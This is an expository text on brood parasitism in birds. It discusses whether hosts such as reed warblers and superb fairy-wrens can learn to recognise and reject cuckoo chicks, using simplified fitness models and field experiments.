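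The Hungarian birds' behaviour is harder to explain by equilibrium than that of the Japanese birds, because cuckoos parasitise about 64% of nests in the area. At that rate, under the formula, acceptance is the better strategy only if a rejecter would make mistakes nearly nine times out of ten. A first-time breeder should therefore start rejecting almost at once, even if she loses some of her own eggs as a result. Most of these females did not, which suggests either that they need more experience to recognise a foreign egg or that their learning period suits places with fewer cuckoos.

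Experience can also make a bird stricter about foreign eggs within a day. In *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023) tested American robins, which reject deep blue eggs only about half the time. Robins that had just had a cowbird-like egg in the nest rejected 18 of 23 deep blue eggs the next day, while those given an egg like their own rejected 9 of 20. But these robins were learning about foreign eggs, and the researchers say there is little experimental evidence that first-time breeders learn to recognize their own.

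### When the first brood is a cuckoo

A female with a cuckoo egg in her first clutch also sees her own eggs, but a parent with a cuckoo chick in its first brood usually sees only that chick, because the cuckoo has evicted the rest. Lotem built his 1993 model on this difference. As Davies summarises the result, when the parasite grows up alone, a parent does better to accept any chick in its nest than to learn which chicks are its own.

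A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose a learner accepts whatever is in its first brood, remembers it, and from then on rejects any chick that looks different. An accepter raises every chick in its nest. Let *p* be the parasitism rate and *B* the value of a brood of the parent's own young. A parent that rejects a cuckoo chick recovers a share *r* of *B*, because it can nest again or save its strength for the next season.

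Learners and accepters do equally well in the first season. In any later season, there are two cases in which they differ:

- The first brood was the parent's own and the later one is a cuckoo. This has probability (1 − *p*)*p*. The learner rejects the cuckoo and gains *rB*.
- The first brood was a cuckoo and the later one is the parent's own. This has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The learner rejects its own young and loses *B*.

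The two probabilities are equal, so the average difference is

*p*(1 − *p*)*rB* − *p*(1 − *p*)*B* = −*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*B*.

This is negative at every parasitism rate between 0 and 100% as long as *r* is less than 1. For every parent that learns correctly and later meets a cuckoo, another raises a cuckoo first and later meets its own young. The parent that raised a cuckoo first loses more than the other gains.

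Take 100 pairs, a parasitism rate of 20%, four young in a brood and *r* = 0.5.

| First brood | Later brood | Pairs | Effect of learning on young raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own young | Own young | 64 | 0 |
| Own young | Cuckoo | 16 | +32 |
| Cuckoo | Own young | 16 | −64 |
| Cuckoo | Cuckoo | 4 | 0 |

In the later season, 100 accepting pairs raise 320 young and 100 learning pairs raise 288. Learners do not raise more young than accepters at any rate of parasitism. They raise about 10 fewer at a rate of 5% and 50 fewer at 50%, and the difference shrinks at higher rates.

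For a cuckoo host, *r* seems to be less than 1. On the Chikuma River, replacement clutches averaged 4.3 eggs instead of 4.8, and about one nest in seven would receive another cuckoo egg. Even a pair that always nested again would recover only about three-quarters of a brood, and in practice less, because it could not start again until the cuckoo had hatched.

Learning to recognize chicks may be even riskier than the simplified model implies, because in that model a cuckoo is equally likely in every brood. Young females in Japan accepted far more cuckoo eggs than older ones. Multiplying the parasitism rate by the share of cuckoo eggs that females accepted suggests that about 10% of mid-season nests would hatch a cuckoo, compared with about 2% of early-season nests. If mid-season nests represent first broods and early-season nests represent later ones, learning would benefit the host only if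 rejecting one cuckoo chick were worth about five whole broods. Learning about chicks from the first brood is more dangerous when a host's ability to reject eggs depends more on experience.

### Eggs, and chicks that grow up together

Learning works for eggs because misimprinting does much less harm. Among the same 100 females at a parasitism rate of 20%, 80 see only their own eggs in the first season and 20 also see a cuckoo egg. Those 20 may accept cuckoo eggs for the rest of their lives, but they also accept their own, so they do no worse than birds that never learn. Of the other 80, 16 meet a cuckoo egg in the later season. If each saves three of her four eggs by rejecting it, learning saves 48 eggs. Mistakes reduce this gain and can cancel it where cuckoos are rare.

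The same reasoning applies to parasites whose chicks grow up beside the host's young. A parent whose first brood includes a parasite will accept both kinds of chick, but one that sees only its own young in that brood can reject a strange chick later. Hosts of these parasites should therefore be more likely to evolve chick recognition, and the parasites should then evolve chicks that look like the host's.

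Davies reports that parasitic chicks resemble host young more often when the two grow up together. In the classic case, the young of Africa's *Vidua* finches share a nest with the chicks of other finches and have the same colours and patterns inside their mouths as the host chicks. The model predicts this, but Davies noted in 1999 that experimenters still had to test whether such hosts learn what their chicks look like and reject strange ones.

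However, most of these hosts do not seem to reject parasitic chicks. *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts of nonevicting avian brood parasites be favored?* (Lawes and Marthews, 2003) models hosts that imprint on their first brood, with cowbirds as the main example. In the model, recognizing chicks is worthwhile only if few host young survive alongside the parasite, parasitism is heavy and clutches are large. Real hosts seldom meet all three conditions. On average, the parasitic chick does too little harm for the benefit of rejecting it to outweigh the harm from the host's mistakes.

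The survival of the host's young matters because an accepter with a cowbird in the nest still raises some of its own. Suppose that in a parasitised nest an accepter raises a share *a* of a normal brood and a rejecter raises a share *s*, and that a rejecter loses an average share *c* of each unparasitised brood by mistake. For parents that have learned correctly, rejection is better when the parasitism rate *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *s* − *a*). If *s* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.05, the break-even rate is about 6% when no host young survive beside the parasite and 20% when 60% of a normal brood survives. This is again a simplification, not the model that Lawes and Marthews used.

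The hosts that suffer most from cowbirds could also face the cuckoo hosts' problem of learning from the wrong chick. Eastern phoebes, for example, lose almost all of their young once a cowbird hatches, so a first-time parent may spend nearly all of its time with the cowbird chick and could learn to recognize only that one. Learning to recognize chicks is therefore safest where host young survive well, but parents gain least from it there.

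### Objections to the learning assumption

Tomáš Grim has criticised the misimprinting argument in two reviews. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, accepts that the model is elegant but argues that many hosts do not meet its assumption that a first-time breeder cannot tell a parasite from its own offspring. In several host species, first-year birds often reject foreign eggs, and most studies have found no effect of a female's age on rejection. Other hosts reject almost every foreign egg, so they have no group of inexperienced birds that accept them.

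A recent experiment in north-eastern China supports this objection for eggs that look very different from the host's own. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, put plain budgerigar eggs in 12 nests before the owners had laid and in 10 nests where the owners had laid one egg. All 22 pairs rejected them. The warblers also rejected 10 of 12 budgerigar eggs painted with black spots and added before laying began, but accepted all 30 eggs from other females of their own species.

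Yan and colleagues did not know the birds' ages, so the older ones may have remembered their eggs from earlier years. But probably not all 22 pairs had bred before. If a fifth of the females had been first-time breeders unable to reject, the chance of 22 rejections in a row would have been less than 1%. Some birds can probably recognise a very odd egg without having seen their own. The results from Japan support this, since most mid-season females there also rejected the dark brown eggs. Learning seems to matter mainly for eggs that resemble the host's own.

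Grim's other objections concern chicks directly. Lotem's model does not apply to a parent with an inborn idea of what its young look like, because it cannot learn to recognise the wrong chick as its own. Lotem acknowledged this limit. The model also does not apply to a parent that rejects chicks without recognising them, for example by deserting a nest that holds only one chick or whose young have needed food for too long. According to Grim, the few studies that had compared hosts' responses to parasitic chicks with their breeding experience also did not support misimprinting.

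Grim (2006), in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, proposes another explanation for why so few hosts reject chicks. A host that rejects most parasitic eggs seldom meets a parasitic chick, so selection for recognising the chick is weak. Based on the Japanese figures, the ability to reject chicks would add only about 1% to a season's breeding output if cuckoos hatch in about 2% of experienced females' nests and rejecting one recovers half a brood.

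Lotem and his co-authors thought that great reed warblers should have had time to evolve some chick recognition, unless the benefit was extremely low. Grim argues that the benefit is very low. If he is right, chick rejection should evolve mainly in hosts that fail to reject the parasite's eggs, and several hosts that reject chicks do accept the eggs. The dunnock is an exception, since it accepts both the cuckoo's egg and its chick. The danger of misimprinting could explain this, but so could lag or a parasitism rate too low to favor rejection.

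### How much of the argument survives

Grim's objections limit where Lotem's argument applies, but they do not refute it. If parents could recognise their chicks only by imprinting on a first brood, hosts of evicting cuckoos would do better not to try to recognise them. The argument does not explain why these hosts have not evolved another way of rejecting cuckoo chicks, as superb fairy-wrens and gerygones have.

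Even for hosts that learn, the conclusion depends on two further assumptions. One is that a parent that has raised only a cuckoo will always reject its own young. If it does so with probability *m* instead, the average loss is *m* times as large, and learning is worthwhile if *r* is greater than *m*. The young warblers that sat on brown eggs and still accepted their own suggest that *m* could be well below 1, at least for eggs. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment with great reed warbler chicks.

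The other assumption is that learning ends with the first brood. A parent could instead accept everything in its first two broods and afterwards reject only chicks unlike any it had raised. It would reject its own young only if both broods had been cuckoos, so a second brood removes most of the danger of misimprinting on a chick. In the simplified model, such a parent does better than an accepter if *r* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a parasitism rate of 20% and about 0.06 at 6%. *Imprinting as an evolutionary strategy for learning egg recognition in brood parasitism* (2025) reports that, for eggs, continued learning adds little after the first few nests.

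The advantage of patience would be small, though. Many songbirds do not live to raise a third brood, and those that do would rarely find a cuckoo in it. With *p* at 6% and *r* at 0.5, the patient learner loses its advantage if it mistakenly rejects about 3% of its own broods. The danger of learning from the wrong chick may therefore be enough to keep the simplest form of chick recognition from evolving, while weak selection and occasional mistakes may keep the safer forms from evolving.

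## Reed warblers and the cuckoo chick: begging calls and late desertion

Reed warblers that fail to reject a cuckoo egg go on to feed the chick. They will also feed almost any other chick that appears in the nest, including young blackbirds and song thrushes, so a cuckoo does not have to look like a warbler to be accepted. But a cuckoo chick needs a lot of food and, according to Davies, warblers bring a lone cuckoo about as much as they bring an average brood of four of their own. Their willingness to feed strange chicks does not explain why they bring a single chick that much food.

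### What makes a warbler bring food

In experiments published in 1998, Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo chick, and about as much as they bring a single chick of their own. Large size alone therefore does not explain how much food they bring a cuckoo chick.

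The researchers suspected that begging calls explained the difference. A young blackbird or thrush calls about once a second. A cuckoo chick calls 5.6 times a second, and to human ears it sounds like a nest full of warblers. One young warbler calls about 0.3 times a second, and a whole brood about 3.6 times.

When a loudspeaker played cuckoo begging calls beside a blackbird or thrush chick, reed warblers fed the chick as much as they would a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole warbler brood had the same effect. The researchers also played calls to warblers raising ordinary broods, to check that the parents were not just reacting to extra noise. A recording of one warbler chick made no difference, but recordings of a cuckoo or a brood made the parents bring more food.

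Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, explain these results by how warblers feed their own young. Parents combine the sight of open mouths with the sound of begging calls, which together are a better guide to the chicks' hunger than either is alone. A cuckoo has only one mouth to show, so it compensates by calling more, which would explain why it calls faster than a whole brood. Kilner and her co-authors concluded that the cuckoo succeeds by exploiting its hosts' existing sensitivity to begging rather than by copying a brood's display.

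The evidence did not support two other explanations for the rapid calls. Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, found that begging varied with the cuckoo's hunger and served only to obtain food, so the chick does not seem to use it to prevent rejection. The cuckoo also does not need more food than a warbler brood, since it grew at about the same rate as four young warblers and more slowly than a blackbird chick of similar size.

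Parents could protect themselves from this exploitation by responding less to calls, but they would then feed their own young less accurately. Their own young also have less reason than a cuckoo to exaggerate, because a warbler chick would have to share the extra food with its siblings, while a cuckoo gets all of it. Feeding in response to calls therefore works well in nests without a cuckoo, which is most of them, and hosts may keep doing it for that reason.

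### Is the cuckoo chick a supernormal stimulus?

A supernormal stimulus triggers an animal's response more strongly than the natural object for which the response evolved. Herring gulls, for example, preferred a model egg that G. P. Baerends and R. H. Drent had made slightly larger and more finely speckled than the gulls' own. Biologists have often described the cuckoo chick's begging in similar terms, as a display that parents cannot resist.

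If that were true, warblers should bring a cuckoo more food than their own brood, but they do not. They could work harder for a while, as parents do when an experimenter adds chicks to the nest. Davies suggests that the cuckoo gains nothing by pushing its hosts to a rate they cannot sustain.

The cuckoo chick's bright red mouth does not seem to be a supernormal stimulus. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999, *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*) reddened the mouths of some nestlings in the broods of robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, all common cuckoo hosts. The parents gave these nestlings no more food than the others.

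The begging call is a better candidate for a supernormal stimulus. It is far more effective than the call of one young warbler, but the calls of a warbler brood increased feeding of the blackbird and thrush chicks just as much. Overall, the cuckoo is roughly equivalent to a normal brood, so "supernormal" overstates its effect on reed warblers.

The call increases feeding in some unrelated species but not in others. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played recordings at 93 barn swallow nests over three seasons in north-eastern China, where cuckoos rarely use swallows as hosts. Male swallows visited their young less often when they heard cuckoo chicks than when they heard swallow chicks or no recording. Females also made fewer visits when they heard cuckoos raised by Oriental reed warblers, the main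 local host. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, but that cannot explain why the parents fed less than they did with no recording. However, Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which cuckoo calls made red-winged blackbirds feed more, although these American birds are not normal hosts of the common cuckoo.

### Accepting a chick and feeding it enough

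The warblers accepted the blackbird and thrush chicks but brought them less food, so a host can accept a chick without feeding it adequately. The same is true of Bell's vireo, a small North American host of the brown-headed cowbird. Rivers and colleagues (2014) found that vireos fed a single foreign nestling significantly less than they fed a typical brood of four. The vireos did not respond to its begging as they did to that of their own young, and it did worse as a result.

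Rejection of a parasitic chick is hard to recognise in the field. A chick may grow slowly or starve because the parents discriminate against it, or because its begging does not suit that host. Grim therefore warned in the 2011 review that a parasite's poor growth is not in itself evidence of a defence. Good feeding does not rule out later rejection either, since some reed warblers in the Czech Republic bring a chick plenty of food for two weeks and then stop.

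### Cuckoos deserted at two weeks

Tomáš Grim and colleagues reported these desertions in *Nestling discrimination without recognition* (2003). They watched cuckoo chicks in reed warbler nests at fish ponds in the south-east of the country. The warblers deserted about 15% of the chicks (9 of 57), which died in the nest at 14 or 15 days old. Until then, nobody had reported a European host of the common cuckoo rejecting cuckoo chicks.

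These warblers did not seem to recognise the cuckoo as foreign, since they accepted any chick that researchers put in their nests. The 2003 paper therefore proposed that hosts could discriminate without recognition. They would respond to differences between raising a cuckoo and raising their own brood, without needing to know what either chick looks like. The first suggestion was that parents desert a chick that demands more food than a normal brood does at fledging.

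But a cuckoo chick also stays in the nest for 17 to 21 days, while young reed warblers leave after 11 or 12. It is also alone, which is unusual for a warbler brood. Observing parasitised nests could not show which of these differences mattered, because every nest with a cuckoo chick had all of them.

### Length of care or amount of care?

Grim (2006) separated these possibilities in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host* by using only reed warbler chicks. He swapped broods of different ages between nests. For example, a pair whose seven-day-old chicks are replaced with two-day-old ones has about nine more days of feeding, or 16 in total. The pair that receives the seven-day-old chicks has only about four more, or six in total. The first nest is "prolonged" and the second "shortened". In control nests, Grim either left the brood alone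 or exchanged it for one of the same age.

He also adjusted the broods to either one chick or four. A single chick in a prolonged nest needs less than half as much food as a normal brood, even though the parents feed it for longer. If the amount of work causes desertion, the parents should desert mainly prolonged broods of four. If they have a time limit, they should desert prolonged broods of either size. If they respond to having only one chick, they should desert single chicks however long care lasts.

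The swapped broods differed in age by nearly five days on average. Suitable pairs were hard to find, partly because predators took many nests, so the experiment took five breeding seasons.

| Length of care | Chicks in nest | Nests | Desertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged | Four | 13 | 3 |
| Prolonged | One | 14 | 3 |
| Normal | Four or one | 48 | 0 |
| Shortened | Four or one | 30 | 0 |

All six desertions were in the 27 prolonged nests. If the length of care made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 5,000. The parents stayed near the deserted nests but stopped feeding the chicks, so parental death does not explain the result. The desertion rate of 22% did not differ significantly from the 15.8% for cuckoos at the same ponds.

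The evidence that desertion depends on how long parents feed their young is stronger than the evidence that it does not depend on how much they feed them. With only three desertions in each prolonged group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of brood size. But the timing of cuckoo desertions is also evidence against a limit on how much work parents will do. A cuckoo outgrows an average warbler brood at eight or nine days old. If parents deserted because of how much food it took, they should do so soon afterwards, but those that desert keep feeding it for about six more days.

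Parents in prolonged nests might have deserted because their chicks were suddenly replaced with younger ones, which are less valuable to a parent because they are further from independence and more likely to die before reaching it. Grim replies that chicks changed just as much in the shortened nests, where no parents deserted. This is only a partial answer, because those parents received older and more valuable chicks. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that parents typically deserted three to six days after the swap, when the new chicks had been growing normally in the nest. Grim considered replacing broods every day to imitate chicks that grew slowly, but this would have disturbed the nests too much and required far more broods than he could find.

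The time limit also seems loose. Most pairs with prolonged broods did not desert, and their chicks left the nest at a younger age than control chicks. Chicks in shortened broods stayed longer. The difference was only about a day, probably because a chick cannot speed up its development much. Parents therefore seem to hurry slow chicks out of the nest, and a minority abandon those that do not leave.

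Nobody knows how the warblers keep track of time. Grim suggests that they may rely on the hormone prolactin, which promotes parental care. In pied flycatchers, prolactin stays high for 16 or 17 days after incubation begins and then falls sharply, even when experimenters delay hatching. At the time of Grim's suggestion, no one had tested whether the same happens in reed warblers.

### Why a time limit avoids misimprinting

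A time limit avoids the danger in Lotem's model because the parent does not remember what a chick looks like. If the limit is inborn, raising a cuckoo does not change it. If a parent instead learned the limit from its first brood, raising a cuckoo would only make it wait longer. It would then accept later cuckoos, but it would still accept its own young.

Length of care is also a clearer cue than the appearance of a well-matched egg. Control broods always left the nest in less than 13 days, while a cuckoo probably cannot leave before day 16 or 17 because its feet are too weak to grip the reeds. A parent that deserted between those ages would abandon every cuckoo and none of its own normal broods. The cuckoo would have to develop faster to avoid this, since better mimicry would not help, and Grim argues that it already grows as fast as its hosts can feed it.

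### What the rule costs

The main drawback of a time limit is that it acts late. By the time the warblers desert, the cuckoo has destroyed their clutch, and they have incubated its egg and fed it for longer than they would feed their own brood in the nest. They have used up most of the effort that a pair normally puts into one nesting attempt. Even so, Grim estimates that they have provided only about a third of the care needed to raise a cuckoo to independence. Desertion saves them up to another week of feeding the cuckoo in the nest and two or three weeks of feeding it after it leaves, or about a month in all.

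The rule could also make parents desert their own brood if it grew slowly, for instance in bad weather. The experiment shows this is possible, because the chicks that starved were healthy reed warblers. Their parents deserted them after an average of 12.1 days of care, only about a day longer than the average at control nests. Those parents seem to wait less time before deserting than the difference between warblers and cuckoos would allow.

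Even rare mistakes of this kind can cancel out the benefit. Suppose that 10% of nests contain a cuckoo chick and that deserting it lets a pair recover a quarter of a normal brood. The rule is then worthwhile only if parents mistakenly desert fewer than about 2.8% of their own broods. Grim counts no mistakes in 78 nests, but 30 of these were shortened nests, where a time limit would hardly have had time to take effect. The 48 control nests rule out an error rate above about 6%, but not one of 3%. Earlier work at the same ponds also found no desertion of unparasitised broods, so the true rate is probably low in ordinary seasons.

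Under the same assumptions but with no mistakes, deserters have an advantage of just under 3% a generation. Desertion would then take about 500 generations to spread from one bird in 10,000 to 99 in 100. This makes evolutionary lag a plausible reason why most of the Czech warblers still raise the cuckoo. Grim thinks cuckoos have probably parasitized this population for only a short time, which would also explain why the warblers reject few cuckoo eggs.

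The time limit may not have evolved as a defence against cuckoos. Predators take many nests at the ponds, so parents benefit from getting their young out quickly even without cuckoos. Grim argues that abandoning late chicks would have no use in a population without cuckoos, but he grants that the underlying limit on care could have evolved there. Comparing reed warblers with and without a history of parasitism would help to settle this. If both groups are equally likely to desert broods that stay in the nest longer than usual, selection by cuckoos is probably not the cause.

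### The claim that hosts never reject the chick

The Czech observations show that Davies's 1999 statement that even hosts that reject unlike eggs never reject the cuckoo chick is wrong as a general rule, though it was a fair summary of what biologists had reported. The observations do not contradict the narrower claim that no one had shown that a European host recognises the cuckoo chick as foreign. They come from a single population, and about 85% of the cuckoos at the Czech ponds escaped desertion.

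Few researchers had studied how hosts respond to foreign chicks, so it is hard to say how unusual that population is. *Equal rights for chick brood parasites* (Grim 2007) reviewed 73 field studies of the common cuckoo and its hosts from 1985 to 2005. Researchers had tested 54 host species with foreign eggs but only five with foreign chicks. Of the 16 studies that dealt with cuckoo chicks, only two were designed to test whether hosts discriminate against them.

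Many of the studies that did include chicks also ended too early. Grim notes that few researchers followed parasitised nests until the young cuckoo left, although hosts may reject it shortly before then or afterwards. Researchers who stopped checking nests on day 12 would have recorded all nine deserted Czech cuckoos as accepted.

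## Superb fairy-wrens: parents that abandon cuckoo chicks

The superb fairy-wren (*Malurus cyaneus*) of south-eastern Australia rejects cuckoo chicks far more often than the Czech reed warblers do. It weighs about 10 grams and is the main host, within its range, of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, whose chicks evict their nestmates. The shining bronze-cuckoo also uses it occasionally. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003) reported in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young* that fairy-wrens abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's chick and 100% of nests with a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick, but never deserted their own broods.

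Fairy-wrens are much worse at rejecting eggs than at rejecting chicks. *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* lists an ejection rate of only 10.6% for model eggs unlike their own. They seem to eject real cuckoo eggs even less often. *First recorded evidence of ejection of a cuckoo egg* describes a female in Canberra that threw out the egg of a third species, the fan-tailed cuckoo. This was apparently the first time anyone had filmed a superb fairy-wren ejecting a cuckoo egg. The nest is domed and dark inside, and the Horsfield's egg closely resembles the fairy-wren's.

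Langmore and Kilner (2010), in *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens*, argue that fairy-wrens depend on rejecting chicks, the defence that involves the greatest loss of fitness, because cuckoos usually get past the defences that involve less. This agrees with Grim's argument that selection for chick rejection is strong only in hosts that let the parasite's eggs hatch.

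Fairy-wrens seem to use two cues, the presence of a single chick and the sound of its begging. Of these, only the begging call could explain why they treat the two cuckoos differently, because both kinds of chick are alone by the time parents abandon them. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo specialises on fairy-wrens, and its chick sounds more like theirs. Langmore and her co-authors attribute this resemblance to selection by hosts that reject chicks.

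### What a mistake costs

Parents that abandon lone chicks risk losing some of their own young. Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues (2009), in *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren*, report that fairy-wrens sometimes abandon a single chick of their own, and Peter Ryan says in *Africa – Birds & Birding* that they often do. The absence of desertions in 2003 therefore shows only that ordinary broods are safe.

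Broods of one should be uncommon but not rare. Superb fairy-wrens lay two or three eggs, according to *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk*. If each egg independently has a 10% chance of failing, a clutch of two will produce exactly one chick 18% of the time, and a clutch of three about 3% of the time.

A mistake also does less harm than it would in a reed warbler, because the parents lose one chick instead of a full brood. Suppose that a full brood is three young, and that a pair that starts again at once raises an extra fraction *r* of a brood. Abandoning a cuckoo then gains the pair 3*r* young, and abandoning a lone fairy-wren chick gains it 3*r* − 1. If *r* is more than a third, the pair does better to abandon any lone chick, including its own.

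If *r* is only 0.2, abandoning a cuckoo gains 0.6 young and abandoning a lone fairy-wren chick loses 0.4. Suppose also that 5% of unparasitised nests hold a lone chick, and that parents abandon 40% of lone chicks of either species, as if they could not tell the two apart. Abandonment then loses an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.008 young per unparasitised nest and gains an average of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 young per parasitised nest. The break-even parasitism rate is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.24), or about 3%.

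Actual parasitism rates are often well above that. *Superb Fairy-wrens (Malurus cyaneus) increase vigilance near their nest* (Feeney and Langmore 2015) gives rates of 0–37% a season for 1,297 nests in Campbell Park, a woodland reserve in Canberra, between 1999 and 2013. Under these assumptions, fairy-wrens do better to reject lone chicks in most years with cuckoos and slightly better to accept them in years without. The calculation also suggests that the lone-chick rule could have begun as a way of giving up on small broods, and that cuckoo parasitism could have favoured its wider use later.

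### Experience and the sight of adult cuckoos

Fairy-wrens do adjust their behaviour in this way. The 2009 study combined 20 years of observations with two experiments, one moving chicks between nests and the other reducing brood size. Females became more likely to abandon lone chicks as the risk of parasitism rose. Langmore and colleagues inferred this risk from the presence of adult cuckoos. In years without cuckoos, the fairy-wrens suppressed chick rejection.

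By contrast, females that had already raised a brood were more likely than first-time breeders to abandon a lone cuckoo and also more likely to accept a lone fairy-wren chick. A stricter cut-off would have made them reject both kinds of chick more often. Experienced females therefore seem better at telling the chicks apart or at knowing when a cuckoo is likely.

Fairy-wrens need experience to know when a cuckoo is likely. In *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus*, Langmore, Feeney and colleagues (2012) showed fairy-wrens a freeze-dried shining bronze-cuckoo at four sites around Canberra, all within 3.5 kilometres of one another. At the two sites with heavy parasitism, the birds mobbed it intensively. At the two where parasitism was rare, they reacted no more strongly to it than to a honeyeater, a harmless bird of similar size. Young females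 move an average of 940 metres from where they hatched, so the populations probably interbreed too much for genetic differences to explain the contrast. Birds that had met cuckoos before also mobbed the specimen when no cuckoos were in the area.

Once a fairy-wren recognises cuckoos, a single encounter can change its behaviour for at least a day. Feeney and Langmore put a cuckoo specimen about two metres from each of 15 nests for five minutes, and a honeyeater specimen near 15 others. They used only groups in which at least one bird had previously lived alongside breeding cuckoos. The groups that saw the cuckoo spent much more of the next hour within ten metres of the nest, and remained more vigilant the following day. The groups that saw the honeyeater did not change their behaviour.

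First-time breeders may therefore make more mistakes either because they have not learned what their own chicks are like, or because they do not recognise adult cuckoos and so fail to become stricter when cuckoos arrive. The 2012 paper leaves both possibilities open. If the first is right, fairy-wrens may still face some risk of misimprinting. If the second is right, inexperience makes them miss cuckoos but should not make them reject their own young later.

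Ryan suggests that fairy-wrens could evolve chick rejection because they breed cooperatively, sometimes with several helpers, so an inexperienced bird is less likely to imprint on the wrong chick. But the helpers are males, while young females leave home within their first year. A first-time mother has usually had no brood of her own to learn from, although her mate or his helpers may have. The idea would work best if experienced males influenced her decision to abandon the nest.

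### Calls learned in the egg

In 2012 Diane Colombelli-Négrel, Sonia Kleindorfer and colleagues described another way for parents to identify their young. They had put microphones in superb fairy-wren nests in South Australia to record anti-predator calls, and found that females called to their eggs. Yong (2012), in *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks*, reports that the team monitored 15 nests and that a sitting female called about once every four minutes. The call is a trill of one or two seconds, with an element that differs from female to female. Each female's chicks beg with a similar sound after they hatch.

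To test whether chicks inherit the sound, the researchers swapped eggs between 22 nests. According to Scientific American's *Wrens Teach Eggs to Sing*, the chicks from these eggs used the call of the female that had incubated them, not their biological mother's. Superb fairy-wrens usually stop calling to the nest on the day the eggs hatch, so the chicks must have done much of their learning inside the egg. Chicks also matched the call more closely if the female had called more often. The male learns the same element from his mate, who uses it when she begs him for food.

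Cuckoo embryos have less time than fairy-wren embryos to learn the female's call. Females start calling about ten days after they lay, around five days before their own embryos hatch, but the cuckoo hatches sooner and hears the call for only about two days. This is probably why its begging call matches the female's call less well, but Science News' *Birds have clever solution for a cuckoo conundrum* notes that scientists are not sure why cuckoos fail to learn it. Cuckoo embryos might be unable to learn calls however long they listened. Playing a female's call to cuckoo eggs for five days could distinguish between the two explanations.

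The researchers also broadcast the begging call of a foreign chick at fairy-wren nests to test whether parents respond to it. Both parents refused to feed the chicks inside. The chicks were the parents' own and looked the same as before, so the wrong call was enough to stop the feeding. Yong reports that parents with a cuckoo in the nest spent less time feeding the chick and more time making alarm calls and scanning their surroundings.

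These results explain how fairy-wrens could recognise a cuckoo, but not how much of the 40% abandonment is due to the learned call. That figure comes from Langmore's work around Canberra, while parasitism was very low at the South Australian site. Kleindorfer told Scientific American that a cuckoo chick may also improve its call after hatching by trying out different sounds. If it finds one that works before the fairy-wrens give up, they may raise it.

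The call cannot help parents immediately after hatching either. According to *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, begging calls become distinct enough for parents to tell chicks apart when the chicks are about three or four days old. By then the cuckoo has usually evicted the rest of the brood, so rejection saves the parents only time and work.

### Why the call avoids misimprinting

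Experiments show that misimprinting is a real danger in at least one bird, the American coot. Coots often lay in each other's nests, and Shizuka and Lyon found that parents use their first-hatched chick as the standard for judging later ones. Ryan reports that when the researchers gave parents a foreign chick first, the coots discriminated against their own young.

Superb fairy-wren chicks learn a call from their mother, rather than the reverse, and she already knows it before her eggs hatch. Even if her first brood is a cuckoo, its begging does not match her call, so she can reject it without having seen a chick of her own. If she accepts it by mistake, her call does not change, and she can still teach it to her next clutch. Her mate is also protected, as long as he learns the call from her and not from the chick.

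The example used for Lotem's model has 100 pairs, a parasitism rate of 20%, four young in a brood and half a brood recovered after each rejection. Parents that learned from their first brood raised 32 fewer young than accepters in the later season. With the same numbers, parents that compared every chick with the mother's call and never made a mistake would reject 20 cuckoos and raise 40 more young than accepters in each season. If they rejected only 40% of the cuckoos, they would still raise 16 more.

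Mistakes would also do less lasting harm. A parent whose chicks happen to copy the call badly can nest again and may get a better match, whereas a misimprinted parent rejects brood after brood of its own. In the same example, a pair that abandoned one of its own broods would lose two young on average, since it recovers the other two by nesting again. With 40% of cuckoos rejected, the parents could mistakenly abandon up to 8 of their 80 unparasitised broods before the benefit disappeared.

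Fairy-wrens still need some experience to judge chicks well, however. If parents used only the match between the chick's call and the mother's, first-time mothers should judge chicks about as well as older ones, but in the 2009 study they did not. Langmore and her co-authors suggest that females may refine their idea of a fairy-wren chick as they breed. Fairy-wrens could start with the learned call as a safe cue and add others later, which would limit the damage if their first brood were a cuckoo.

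### Did the call evolve against cuckoos?

Females of related species also call to their eggs. Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures*, recorded 125 females of eight species (seven fairy-wrens and a related grasswren). All the females called in the nest during incubation, and in every species the calls included an element like the chicks' begging. The researchers suggest that the behaviour is ancestral, at least within this family. If so, it could have existed before superb fairy-wrens used it to reject cuckoos, although cuckoos may also have parasitised an ancestor.

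Evidence that embryos learn is weaker in the other species. Chicks resembled their mothers more closely when the mothers called slowly, as expected if slow calls are easier to learn. But call speed and the number of introductory notes together explained only about 14% of the variation, and the researchers could not rule out a genetic link between a mother's calling speed and her chicks' ability to copy her. Red-backed fairy-wrens also keep calling for up to six days after their eggs hatch, so their chicks may learn partly in the nest, where a young cuckoo could also hear the calls.

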